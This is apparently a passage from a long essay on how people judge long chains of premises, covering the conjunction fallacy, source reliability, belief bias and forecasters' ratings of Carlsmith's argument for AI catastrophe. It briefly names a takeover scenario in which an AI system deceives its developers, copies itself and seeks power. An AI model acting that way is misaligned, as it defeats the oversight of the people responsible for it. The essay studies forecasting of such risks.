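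This result is the one most relevant to arguments about AI. Someone who hears how an AI system might deceive its developers, copy itself and then take over may find the whole sequence more likely than the bare claim that AI will take over. The story may reasonably raise her estimate if it describes a danger she hadn't considered, but she should then judge the bare claim to be at least as likely as the story. The same effect can make a reassuring story seem more likely, such as one in which companies notice the problem, cooperate and fix it.

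Tversky and Kahneman wrote their problems to produce errors, so the 85% error rate isn't an estimate of how often people commit the fallacy in ordinary life. When they left out Linda's description and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone answered correctly. In another version of the heart-attack problem, 65% of people went wrong when asked what percentage of men fitted each description, but only 25% did when asked how many men out of 100 fitted each one. The rate fell to 11% when they first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55.

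The broader tendency to overestimate combined probabilities is more robust. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom (1981) compared repeated events with unique ones, and causally linked events with unlinked ones. People seemed to use different strategies in different situations, but all of them led to overestimates.

### Coloured boxes with known proportions

Linda's story has no correct probability, so it can show that someone's answers are inconsistent but not how far off they are. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, used boxes of marbles to measure the error. On a screen, 29 students at the University of Basel, most of whom had taken a statistics course, saw five coloured boxes of solid and striped marbles. The share of solid marbles was 95% in two of the boxes and 80%, 50% and 20% in the others.

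The students didn't know these figures at first. They watched the computer draw 40 marbles from each box, in exactly the right proportions. They then estimated the chance of drawing a solid or striped marble from one box, and the chance of drawing a particular pair from two boxes. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of a bonus. Two students dropped out, and the remaining 27 watched another 40 draws from each box and made their estimates again.

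In the first round, estimates for pairs were on average 0.18 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, while estimates for single marbles were only 0.03 too high. After the second set of draws, estimates for pairs were still 0.17 too high. In both rounds, students rated the pair as more likely than one of its two marbles in about half of all judgments about pairs. Experience helped them tell likely pairs from unlikely ones, and the correlation between their estimates and the true probabilities rose from 0.41 to 0.62. But learning more about the separate boxes did not correct the general overestimate, which suggests that the students erred in how they combined the chances.

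Nilsson and colleagues think that many people take a weighted average of the two probabilities and give more weight to the lower one. With the weight they used in their tests, the formula is

estimate = 0.8 × lower probability + 0.2 × higher probability.

Suppose one box has 50% solid marbles and the other has 80%. The chance of drawing two solid marbles is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 56%. This is 16 points too high, and it commits the conjunction fallacy because it exceeds the 50% chance for the first box alone. In the first round, the weighted average fitted better than multiplication for 14 of the 19 students who answered consistently enough to test. In the second round it still fitted most of them better, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

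A second experiment, with 41 students and four boxes, tested whether multiplication is hard to do in one's head. Half the students could see their own estimates for the single boxes while they judged pairs, and the others had to remember them. The average overestimate was 0.08 with the memory aid and 0.20 without it. Students made conjunction errors in 41% of judgments with the aid and 58% without it, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

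By the last round, eight of the 20 students who had the aid made conjunction errors in under 10% of their judgments, but six made them in over 90%. Writing down the parts helped people who knew to multiply the probabilities, but it only made those who averaged them do so more consistently.

Participants in these experiments combined at most two boxes. But if people also average over longer series, they will hardly discount an argument for its length. Six premises at 80% each average 80%, and so do twelve, although their products are 26% and 7%.

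### Noise in correct reasoning

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people follow probability theory but make random mistakes. In their model, a person estimates how often it rains by recalling past days and counting the rainy ones. Each time, there is a small chance d of misreading a day, so that a rainy day counts as dry or a dry day as rainy. If the true probability is P, the average estimate is

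(1 − 2d)P + d.

When d is 10%, an event that is 95% likely gets an average estimate of 86%, because there are more rainy days to misread as dry than dry days to misread as rainy. An event that is 5% likely gets 14%, and one that is 50% likely stays at 50%. Random mistakes therefore pull estimates towards 50%. Most conjunctions have low probabilities, so the mistakes raise their estimates. Individual estimates also vary, so a person will sometimes rate a conjunction above one of its parts by chance when the two are almost equally likely.

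The model makes a surprising prediction. In probability theory,

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B).

If the same noise affects all four estimates, it should cancel out, and people's average answers should obey this rule even when each answer is biased. Costello and Watts tested this by asking 83 people to estimate the chances of various kinds of Irish weather, both single events and pairs of events. They committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases, yet the two sides of the equation differed on average by only 0.66 on a scale of 0 to 100.

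Averaging predicts the same result, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that people reason correctly apart from noise. Suppose a person gives 80% of the weight to the lower probability when judging "A and B", and 80% to the higher one when judging "A or B". For events at 50% and 80%, her estimates are 56% and 74%, which add up to 130%, just as 50% and 80% do. In a later paper, *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (2016), Costello and Watts acknowledge that the averaging model also predicts this.

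The noise account, unlike the other, predicts that the people whose answers are least consistent will make the most errors. Nilsson and colleagues asked for each estimate twice in their first experiment and found almost no correlation between a student's inconsistency and their rate of conjunction errors. In the second experiment, the six students with the memory aid who nearly always made the error were also the most consistent group. Costello and Watts did find a correlation, of 0.57, between noise and conjunction errors. However, they inferred each person's noise from how much the sum of their estimates for the parts of an event, including conjunctions, exceeded their estimate for the whole. Anyone who overestimates conjunctions for any reason will score highly on that measure, so the correlation is weaker evidence for the noise account than it appears to be.

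The averaging explanation has difficulties too. A weighted average can't be higher than both of its parts, but Tversky and Kahneman found that 48% of students ranked a conjunction as more probable than either of its parts. The conjunction was that a runner would finish the second half of a mile in under 1:55 and the whole mile in under four minutes. Averaging also ignores whether two events are connected, although a connection clearly mattered in the heart-attack problem.

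Neither the averaging model nor the noise model, in its simple form, fits the full range of results. Costello and Watts report fallacy rates from about 10% for some conjunctions to 85% for others, but averaging with some random variation implies a rate of at least half, and the original noise model implies a rate of at most half. Allowing more noise for conjunctions than for single events removes the upper limit, but it also makes the noise model easier to fit to any result. Some researchers have proposed models that use the mathematics of quantum theory, in which answering one question changes the answer to the next. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) points out that even a trivial non-quantum model can reproduce the basic fallacy, so fallacy rates alone won't settle which explanation is right.

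The marble experiments make it likely that some people multiply the probabilities, at least when the figures are in front of them, and others average them. A story that fits together well can then raise the estimate further.

### Splitting an event into parts

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler studied how people judge the parts of an event separately. According to their support theory, published in 1994, describing an event in more detail draws attention to possibilities that people would otherwise overlook. For example, someone might estimate the chance of dying in an accident, then give separate estimates for car accidents, falls, drowning and other accidents that add up to more. Costello and Watts explain that the excess grows with the number of parts. But when people judge just two possibilities, one of which must be true, their estimates add up to about 100% on average.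 Support theory needed an extra assumption to explain the second result, while the noise model predicts both.

In the noise model, splitting an event into n separate possibilities adds (n − 1)d to its total estimated probability. If d is 5%, an event with a true probability of 30% gets an average estimate of 32%. If the event is split into six kinds, each with a true probability of 5%, each kind gets an average estimate of 9.5%. These add up to 57%, nearly twice the original estimate, even though no one has learned anything new about the event.

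Naming a specific possibility can lead people to judge it more common than a broader category that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was about 13. The median was under 5 for seven-letter words with "n" as the second-to-last letter, which include all the "ing" words but are harder to think of.

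Listing separate dangers from AI will therefore tend to raise people's estimates of catastrophe, and listing safeguards will tend to raise their estimates of safety. If nobody lists the ways a catastrophe could happen, people are likely to underestimate the chance that at least one of them occurs, as they did with the twelve spinners. A listener can therefore overestimate the chance of one vivid path to disaster while underestimating the overall chance of disaster.

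When people see a list of stages that must all happen, the accuracy of their estimate depends on whether they guess the combined probability or multiply the probabilities of the stages. Fischhoff found that people judged a very small probability more accurately when he showed it on one spinner than when he divided it among three. People who guessed the combined probability from three spinners overestimated it. They would have been much closer if they had written down an estimate for each spinner and multiplied, because their estimates for single spinners were quite accurate.

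### Whole stories and multiplied stages

These findings are compatible with Yudkowsky's complaint that stage-by-stage estimates come out too low, because he is describing people who rate each stage and multiply, while most of the experiments tested people who judged the whole conjunction at once. The same person can err in both directions. In the first experiment by Nilsson and colleagues, students' estimates for boxes with 95% solid marbles averaged only about 83%. Suppose someone with that estimate draws one marble from each of six such boxes. The true chance that all six are solid is 0.95⁶, or 74%. She would get 0.83⁶, or 33%, by multiplying her estimates, and 83% by averaging them.

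So experiments support the charge that people shade their estimates for likely stages towards the middle, but this bias may shrink with practice. In the second experiment, students saw 100 marbles from each box in every round, and those with the memory aid gave a box with 85% coloured marbles an average of 83%. Students in the first experiment also overestimated unlikely events, rating the 5% chance of a striped marble at about 24%. Multiplying two such estimates gives nearly 6%, while the true chance of two striped marbles is 0.25%.

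The experiments do not show that people fail to adjust their probability estimates for later stages when they assume that earlier ones succeeded. The marbles and spinners were independent, so success with one did not change the probability of success with the next, but Carlsmith's premises may not be independent.

There are other reasons not to apply these results directly to long arguments. Most of the conjunctions had only two or three parts. The students could learn the share of marbles in a box by watching, and no one disputed it, whereas people disagree about nearly every premise of the AI argument. It is also easy to imagine Linda as a feminist, so adding that detail makes her story seem more natural. A premise about an AI system hiding its goals may have the opposite effect on someone who has never heard of the idea. The experiments with marbles and short stories didn't test this,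 because none of their statements was strange enough to make people reject it or wonder about the person who made it.

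## Experiments on how people judge surprising claims and their sources

Both the Bovens–Hartmann and Olsson models imply that people should usually trust a source less after it makes a claim they find unlikely. Collins and colleagues ran five experiments to test whether people do this.

### How an odd claim affects trust in the speaker

The first two experiments used short texts on six topics. Each claim was either expected or unexpected, and its source either reliable or unreliable. Each participant saw only one of the four resulting versions. In one text, Michael, who is either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, says that one of the best remedies for a severe cough is plenty to drink (expected) or valium (unexpected). Ninety-nine people, mostly recruited through Lund University, rated how convincing each claim was from 0 to 10, before and after learning who had made it. Another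 131 rated how reliable each source was, before and after learning what the source had said. Collins and colleagues then repeated both experiments with 79 online workers in each, using five of the topics.

| Average change on the 0–10 scale | First sample | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a claim, after learning that a reliable source made it | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Belief in a claim, after learning that an unreliable source made it | −0.72 | −1.73 |
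| Trust in a source, after hearing an expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Trust in a source, after hearing an unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

The last figure is small enough to be due to chance, so the repeat didn't confirm that unexpected claims reduce trust, possibly because the online workers were less surprised. Before learning the source, they rated the convincingness of the unexpected claims 4.3 on average, compared with 3.0 in the first sample.

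Claims attributed to unreliable sources were less convincing than the same claims with no source. Collins and colleagues take this as support for Olsson's model, in which a listener can treat a source's claim as evidence that the claim is false. A simpler explanation is that people may assume somebody sensible made an unattributed claim, and they drop that assumption when they learn that the speaker is a drug addict. An addict also has an obvious motive to recommend valium.

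The third study did not mention reliability. Its 416 participants read that Michael had told someone about a cough remedy and later told the same person that a new medicine called Fluentem can prevent heart attacks and strokes. They rated only the second claim, which Collins and colleagues had designed to seem neither likely nor unlikely. Ratings were 0.64 points lower when the first claim was unexpected than when it was expected. A third group, who read only the second claim, gave it almost the same ratings as people who had first read an expected claim. The unexpected claim therefore seems to have hurt Michael's credibility more than the expected claim helped it, although the comparison between the unexpected claim and no first claim fell short of the standard that Collins and colleagues had set for a firm result.

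So one strange statement can make an unrelated statement from the same person less convincing, even when nobody has drawn attention to the speaker's reliability. The drop was modest, about 6% of the scale. Six strange premises from one speaker might cause a much larger drop, but the experiment tested only one strange statement.

### When several people make the same strange claim

In *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018) studied what happens when other people repeat an unlikely claim. They asked 100 people how likely the British stock market was to crash within six months. The average answer was 29%, although the text gave the historical rate as 5%. Participants rated economists' reliability at predicting crashes at an average of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then read three economists' forecasts of a crash, one at a time.

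After the first economist forecast a crash, people thought a crash more likely but trusted the economist less, as the Bovens–Hartmann model implies. As a second and third economist agreed, belief in a crash rose to 65% and trust in the first economist recovered to about 0.62, although the first had said nothing new. In a second scenario, biologists predicted growth in Norway's salmon population, which people already thought 77% likely, and trust in the biologists hardly changed.

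Madsen and colleagues tested only the direction of these changes, and the size of the increase in belief fits the model poorly. Suppose someone thinks a crash has a 29% chance of happening and that each of three independent economists has a 64% chance of being reliable. If all three predict a crash, then under the model she should be at least 90% sure of one, even if unreliable economists always predict a crash. The participants' average was much lower, at 65%. They may have doubted that reliable economists are always right, or that the three had reached their views separately.

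Participants then imagined that all three economists had studied at the same school and used the same models. If the school was known for sloppy teaching, belief in a crash fell from 65% to 32%, almost back to where it had started. If the school had an excellent reputation, belief still fell to 55%. Excellent training is a reason to trust all three more, but economists who use the same models can also make the same mistake, so it is hard to say whether this smaller fall was an error. Similarly, a listener has reason to give less weight to agreement among people who warn her about AI if most of them taught one another, or among people who reassure her if they all work for one company.

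### How the strength of evidence and the source combine

In a Bayesian model, the strength of evidence matters more when the source is trusted. Suppose a listener is 50% confident in a claim. If she fully trusted the source, weak evidence would raise her confidence to 60% and strong evidence would raise it to 90%. If she thinks there is only a 60% chance that the source is reliable, and that an unreliable source would report at random, the same evidence raises it to 56% and 74%. Strong evidence therefore raises her confidence by 30 percentage points more than weak evidence when she trusts the source, but by only 18 points more when she doubts it.

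Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, looked for this pattern among 97 sixth-form students in Wales. The students read short dialogues in which, for example, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because research has found no side effects. Dave mentions either one experiment or fifty, which he read about in either the journal *Science* or a junk email. The students then rated how convinced Jimmy should be. Their ratings depended on both the source and the number of experiments, and were especially high when Dave had read about fifty experiments in *Science*, as the model predicts.

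The second experiment is harder to interpret. 120 undergraduates rated how strongly they believed that an energy drink called FIZZ would increase their energy, before and after reading a message from a consumer watchdog or a junk email. The strongest message cited test results, a weaker one quoted athletes, and the weakest mentioned bubbles. The source made a clear difference only when the message quoted athletes. The test results changed beliefs about as much when they came from the junk email as from the watchdog, although the students had no way to check them. Hahn and colleagues consider this compatible with their account, since more evidence makes less difference when a belief is already strong. But that allows the source to matter either more or less as the message gets stronger, so almost any result would fit. With 20 students in each group, the experiment could also have missed a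 real difference.

### Doubts about the speaker and the conjunction fallacy

As in the example of the town council and the castle, a plausible detail can make a longer story more credible than a shorter one. Bovens and Hartmann suggested that this could explain the conjunction fallacy. Participants who think the experimenter may be unreliable can sometimes be right to believe a report of two things more than a report of only the less likely one. The suggestion is reasonable, since psychologists do sometimes deceive participants.

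Jarvstad and Hahn (2009), in *Unreliable Sources and the Conjunction Fallacy*, tested the source-based account of the conjunction fallacy on 60 students. The students read about Bill, who is 34, intelligent, unimaginative and good at mathematics. One group said how much they would believe that he is an accountant, that he plays jazz for a hobby, and that both are true. Two other groups also got a third statement, which was likely for one group and unlikely for the other (that he surfs). If the account is right, a likely third statement should raise trust in the speaker and make the fallacy more common, and an unlikely one should make it less common.

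In fact, 60% of students committed the fallacy with two statements, 60% with a likely third statement and 45% with an unlikely third. The difference between 60% and 45% could easily be chance. The test was also weak because students didn't rate the supposedly likely third statement clearly above 50%. But the source model did no better than chance at predicting which students would commit the fallacy. Its predictions were correct for 50% of students, compared with 62% for simple averaging.

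The follow-up, *Source Reliability and the Conjunction Fallacy* (Jarvstad and Hahn, 2011), also found evidence against the model. Neither adding statements nor making the sources more reliable changed the error rate as predicted. Another experiment, however, found that people infer a source's reliability from how likely its statements are. People therefore seem to revise their trust much as the model predicts, but this explains little of the conjunction fallacy.

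### Judging whether an unbelievable conclusion follows

People also resist unbelievable conclusions when their only task is to say whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Psychologists call this belief bias and usually study it with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes a classic experiment by Jonathan Evans and his colleagues that included this argument: no addictive things are inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some cigarettes are not addictive. The argument is valid, but fewer than half of the participants accepted arguments of this kind.

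| Share of people who called the argument valid | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

According to most theories, such results showed that people reason better when a conclusion is unbelievable, perhaps because they check the argument harder. But Trippas and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 993 participants and found that unbelievable conclusions made people less willing to call an argument valid and, on the whole, no better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, although this varied with people's reasoning ability. Someone who rejects an argument because its conclusion sounds absurd may therefore not have examined it more carefully than one she accepted.

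Cruz, Hayes and colleagues, in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, object to treating logic and belief as rivals, because a logic of probabilities also covers uncertain premises. Suppose a person thinks there is only a 2% chance that some cigarettes are not addictive. If she agrees that a two-premise argument for this claim is valid, she must think there is at most a 2% chance that both premises are true. She can reasonably refuse to believe the conclusion, but she is wrong if she says that it doesn't follow from the premises.

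### Mixed evidence about the death penalty

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) provided the best-known evidence that people judge research by whether they like its results. The experiment included 48 Stanford students, half firm supporters of capital punishment and half firm opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not, along with criticisms of both. The students rated how well each study had been done, from −8 to 8.

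| Average rating | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Study finding that the death penalty deters murder | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Study finding that it does not | −1.6 | −0.3 |

Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each preferred the study that agreed with them, which Lord and colleagues called biased assimilation. After reading both studies, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty and opponents said they had become more hostile to it, a result Lord and colleagues reported as attitude polarization.

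Later research supports biased assimilation much better than polarization. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, found substantial biased assimilation on two controversial issues, but the polarization they observed was in people's own reports of how their attitudes had changed. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the original procedure with 118 people and got both of the original results. But Lord and colleagues had given everyone both studies, so they had no comparison group. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence for and against people received, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. The eight corrections in the paper's published *Errata* don't change this finding.

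*Confronting core issues* describes experiments in which GPT-3, an early large language model, wrote personalised arguments against each participant's most deeply held positions. Participants' views became more extreme only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

Jonathan Koehler reported in 1993 that scientists also rate the quality of a study higher when its results match their beliefs. He found this among science graduate students and among practising scientists on both sides of the dispute over parapsychology.

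### When doubting a surprising result is correct

A reader who thinks less of a study because its result surprised her isn't necessarily biased. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to the claim that the death penalty deters murder, and thinks any study of it has a 70% chance of being sound. A sound study gets the right answer, and a flawed one is equally likely to give either. The chance that a study is sound then falls to 32% if it finds deterrence and rises to 81% if it finds none. She should therefore rate two equally careful studies very differently, as the students did.

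But she should still learn from the study she distrusts. Reading it alone should raise her credence in deterrence from 10% to 39%, and reading both studies should leave it at 10%. In this example, biased assimilation is correct, but polarization would be a mistake. This fits Guess and Coppock's finding that people who were randomly assigned evidence moved towards it even when it went against their views.

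Koehler pointed out that a Bayesian could defend the scientists in his experiment. Their preference for results that matched their beliefs was stronger when they judged a study's overall quality than when they judged specifics, such as whether its method of randomisation was adequate. An unexpected result gives reason to suspect a hidden flaw, but little reason to think worse of a procedure that the report fully describes.

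Hahn and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the experiments with coloured chips, in which people revised their beliefs too little. The experimenter had usually fixed the supposedly random draws in advance. Participants who didn't fully trust the experimenter were right to revise less, so some of the apparent bias may have been reasonable suspicion.

However, if nobody has measured a person's prior and her trust, a critic can use this defence to excuse almost any rating by choosing suitable numbers for them. A better experiment would ask each participant, before showing any results, how likely the hypothesis is, how likely a study with this method is to be sound, and how often a flawed study would give each answer. These figures determine how far a particular result should lower her opinion of the study and how far it should change her belief in the hypothesis. If she consistently lowered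 her opinion of the study by more than this, or changed her belief by less, she would be biased by her own standards.

Experimenters could also use a source with a known record. If participants have watched a test give the right answer in 900 of 1,000 cases, one surprising reading should make them doubt that reading but hardly change their opinion of the test. Participants who decide that the test is poor would be overreacting.

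### Making an argument longer

All these experiments varied the content or the source of a message, not how many premises its conclusion needed. The closest evidence comes from studies that compare combinations of two and three statements. In the experiment about Bill, adding an unlikely third statement lowered belief in the combination by about 24 points out of 100. Adding the supposedly likely statement instead lowered it by only about 4 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Yet students rated that statement not much more than 50% likely, so it should have lowered their belief much more, unless they thought it was closely connected with the others.

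Jarvstad and Hahn's 2009 paper also reviews three earlier experiments. In one, by Karl Halvor Teigen and colleagues, adding a likely third part to the Linda problem did not make the conjunction fallacy more common. In another, on results in the 1994 football World Cup, combinations of three outcomes produced fewer fallacies than combinations of two. In the third, by Stephanie Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues, participants received the probabilities of the separate parts, and the fallacy rate was 52% with two parts and 55% with three. These studies mainly counted how often people made the error, so they provide little evidence of how much belief people lost with each added part.

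A rule that the psychologist Robert Wyer proposed in 1976 came closest to the students' ratings of Bill. It takes the average of the separate probabilities and their product, and then goes halfway between the two:

estimate = ½ × (average + product).

If the rule also held for longer series, people would lower their estimates as premises were added, but not nearly enough. They would put the chance that six independent premises, each 80% likely, are all true at 53%, when the right answer is 26%. For twelve premises they would say 43%, when it is 7%. Their estimate would never fall below 40%, however many premises there were. This extrapolates well beyond the two or three statements that the students judged, but it fits Slovic's results with four-event gambles.

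Slippery-slope arguments claim that a harmless first step will lead through others to a bad outcome. Hahn and colleagues cite work by Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) that analyses these arguments in terms of probability, utility and the way accepting one case can shift the boundary of a category. On such an analysis, extra steps weaken the argument only if they make the outcome less likely. An experimenter studying the effect of length could not simply add steps, because this would usually change that probability too, leaving it unclear whether people were reacting to the number of steps or to the added doubt.

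A direct test would give some people an argument in three premises and others the same argument in six, as Carlsmith did on paper, without changing the probability that all the premises are true. It would also need to cover both a familiar subject, such as train connections, and an unfamiliar one, such as AI. If people react to length, they should give less credence to the six-premise version even when the subject is trains. If they react to unfamiliarity, they should give less credence to the AI argument than to an equally probable one about trains, whether it has three premises or six.

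## How forecasters and specialists rated the AI catastrophe argument premise by premise

Dozens of people have assigned their own probabilities to Carlsmith's six premises, and the ratings show which steps they doubt. Someone who discounts the argument because it is strange should rate all its strange premises low, whereas someone who doubts particular claims should rate only those low.

### Superforecasters and the six premises

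The largest set of ratings comes from superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith then worked, recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review his report.

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them listed as AI experts, independently rated the premises. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge each other's views, and other superforecasters added ratings. After a last round of revisions in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median answer to each question.

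| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | September 2022 median | May 2023 median |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The systems are possible and affordable by 2070. | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build. | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage. | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power. | 13.5% | 5% |
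| 6. That is an existential catastrophe. | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the medians | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Median answer for the whole argument | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters rated each of the first three premises higher than Carlsmith did, even in September. Multiplying their May medians gives a 42% chance that all three are true, twice his 21%. So they weren't discounting every unfamiliar step. They gave 80% to one of the stranger claims in the argument, that people will be able to build machines that out-plan the best humans.

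They disagreed with Carlsmith about the last three premises, for which their medians multiply to 0.5% and his figures to about 25%. The biggest gap is on the fifth premise, where they gave 5% and he gave 40%. Many of them could imagine AI systems doing enormous damage, but few expected the damage to grow until humanity had permanently lost control.

Forecasters were split on the sixth premise, which the median does not show. In September, nine of the 21 gave it 95% or more and eight gave it 20% or less. The premise is that a permanent loss of power by nearly everyone would count as an existential catastrophe. Judging it depends largely on values, and Carlsmith said he was especially disinclined to defer to forecasters about it. Some who gave low answers may also have misread the question. One forecaster gave the last three premises 7%, 5% and 6% and the whole argument 5%, although all six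 of that person's ratings multiply to less than 0.01%. Those figures make more sense as repeated estimates of the overall risk than as conditional probabilities. Changing the sixth premise to 95% would raise the May product only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

Unfamiliarity with AI doesn't seem to explain the low totals either. In September, the ten forecasters listed as AI experts gave the whole argument a median probability of about 0.15%, no higher than the other forecasters' median. This is weak evidence, because the group is small and someone can know a lot about AI without having seen this argument before.

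### Why the medians don't multiply

The May medians for the premises multiply to 0.2%, but the group's median answer for the whole argument was 1%. That can happen even if every forecaster multiplies correctly. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 90% and 20%, and another gives them 20% and 90%. Both get 18% for the pair. If a third gives both premises 20%, the medians for the premises are both 20% and multiply to 4%, but the median of the three products is 18%. The gap can also go the other way, because if the third gives both premises 90%, the medians multiply to 81% while the median product is still 18%.

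The product of the medians can therefore be higher or lower than the median answer. In this project, it was three times the median answer in September and a fifth of it in May. The 0.2% is a useful summary of how the group rated the separate steps, but it isn't the group's estimate of the risk.

The result also depends on using the median rather than the mean. The mean of the September answers was about 2.6%, almost nine times the median, because a few people gave answers between 5% and 15%.

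The superforecasters' answers to a related question imply a higher probability of catastrophe, about 2.4%. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that by 2200 humanity would have gone extinct, or had its potential drastically curtailed, because it lost control of AGI. This is compatible with the 1% estimate, because the second question allows another 130 years and leaves the route to catastrophe open, but the difference shows how much an estimate can depend on whether the question specifies a particular path and an early deadline.

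Good Judgment also asked forecasters about the multiple-stage fallacy. It explained the worry that forecasters avoid extreme probabilities or fail to condition on earlier premises. It then asked whether multiplying the premises' probabilities had given them a significantly different result from estimating the probability of catastrophe directly, and in which direction.

Of the 18 people who gave a single number for the whole argument, 13 gave roughly the product of their six premise ratings. Two gave much higher numbers, one answering 5% when the product was less than 0.01%, and the other 15% when it was 0.4%. Another forecaster answered "20% or around 0%", and the lower figure fits that person's ratings, which multiply to about 0.0002%.

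These answers can't show whether multiplying makes estimates too low. People who have just rated six premises already know roughly what the product will be, so their direct estimate is hardly independent of it. A better comparison would have one group estimate the overall probability before seeing the premises, and another group rate only the premises. Even then, a difference between the two results wouldn't show which method was more accurate.

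Carlsmith moved his estimate only somewhat towards the superforecasters'. He didn't find their written arguments very persuasive, and he noted that they have less of a track record on long-term questions. He had also expected many thoughtful people to give lower numbers than his. But he accepted that if high numbers from superforecasters would have made him more confident, low ones should make him less confident, by an amount that depended on how strongly he had expected them.

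### The invited reviewers

Open Philanthropy had earlier asked philosophers, AI researchers and others to review the report. Twelve of these reviews are public, and their estimates for the whole argument run from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. Seven of the reviewers show how differently people arrived at their totals:

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Whole argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
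| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

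Wallace and the software engineer both put the total risk at 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would be able to build such systems by 2070. The engineer thought this very likely, but expected warning signs and feedback to prevent large failures. The same news could therefore change their estimates by very different amounts. If the systems became possible and affordable tomorrow, Wallace's figures would imply a risk of about 17%, and the engineer's about 2.5%.

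Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, well below the 65% he gave for the whole argument. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. Lifland's 30% for the whole argument matches the product of his premise probabilities, but he put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by any route at 35% to 40%, partly because he thought the premises missed some scenarios.

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) examines whether reviewers who rated one premise highly also tended to rate the others highly. Its author converted the ratings to log-odds, a scale on which moving from 1% to 2% counts for about as much as moving from 50% to 67%. The six premises form 15 pairs, and the ratings were positively correlated in 13 of them. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, the chance of at least 13 being positive would be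 0.4%.

The author warns that this calculation deserves almost no trust, and the warning is justified. The same few reviewers produced all 15 correlations, so the correlations aren't independent. The author left out one reviewer and had to fill in missing figures for Soares, who had given several premises a joint rating of 95%, by splitting that rating evenly among them. The author also wonders whether the result would have been published if it had pointed the other way.

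The correlations compare different people, so they show at most that some reviewers are generally more pessimistic than others. That pessimism could come from a belief that is relevant to several premises, such as that institutions handle new dangers badly. The correlations don't show that any one reviewer made the error Yudkowsky describes, which is failing to raise the later ratings enough after assuming that the earlier premises were true. To show that, someone would have to compare a reviewer's rating of a premise on its own with the same reviewer's rating of it after assuming the others.

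### The 2022 tournament

Carlsmith's reviewers mostly worked alone, so we can learn little from their ratings about whether argument can close such gaps. To investigate this, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related fields. They forecast dozens of short- and long-term questions, explained their reasoning, and could earn money by persuading others and by predicting other participants' forecasts.

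The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% for specialists and 2.13% for superforecasters. The tournament did not split either outcome into required steps, so the superforecasters' low estimates were not caused by a six-stage format.

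Part of the gap between superforecasters and specialists wasn't specific to AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Their general sense of how fragile the world is may have influenced all three estimates. But the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which suggests that something about the AI case divided them further, possibly the argument's strangeness, its reliance on theory, or how little evidence there was.

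Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's mind in four months. They think this would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as Bayesians, but less puzzling if they were looking for confirmation on questions where they would not soon be proved wrong. As support for the second explanation, they found that strong believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. These believers also overestimated how much long-range AI risk other participants saw.

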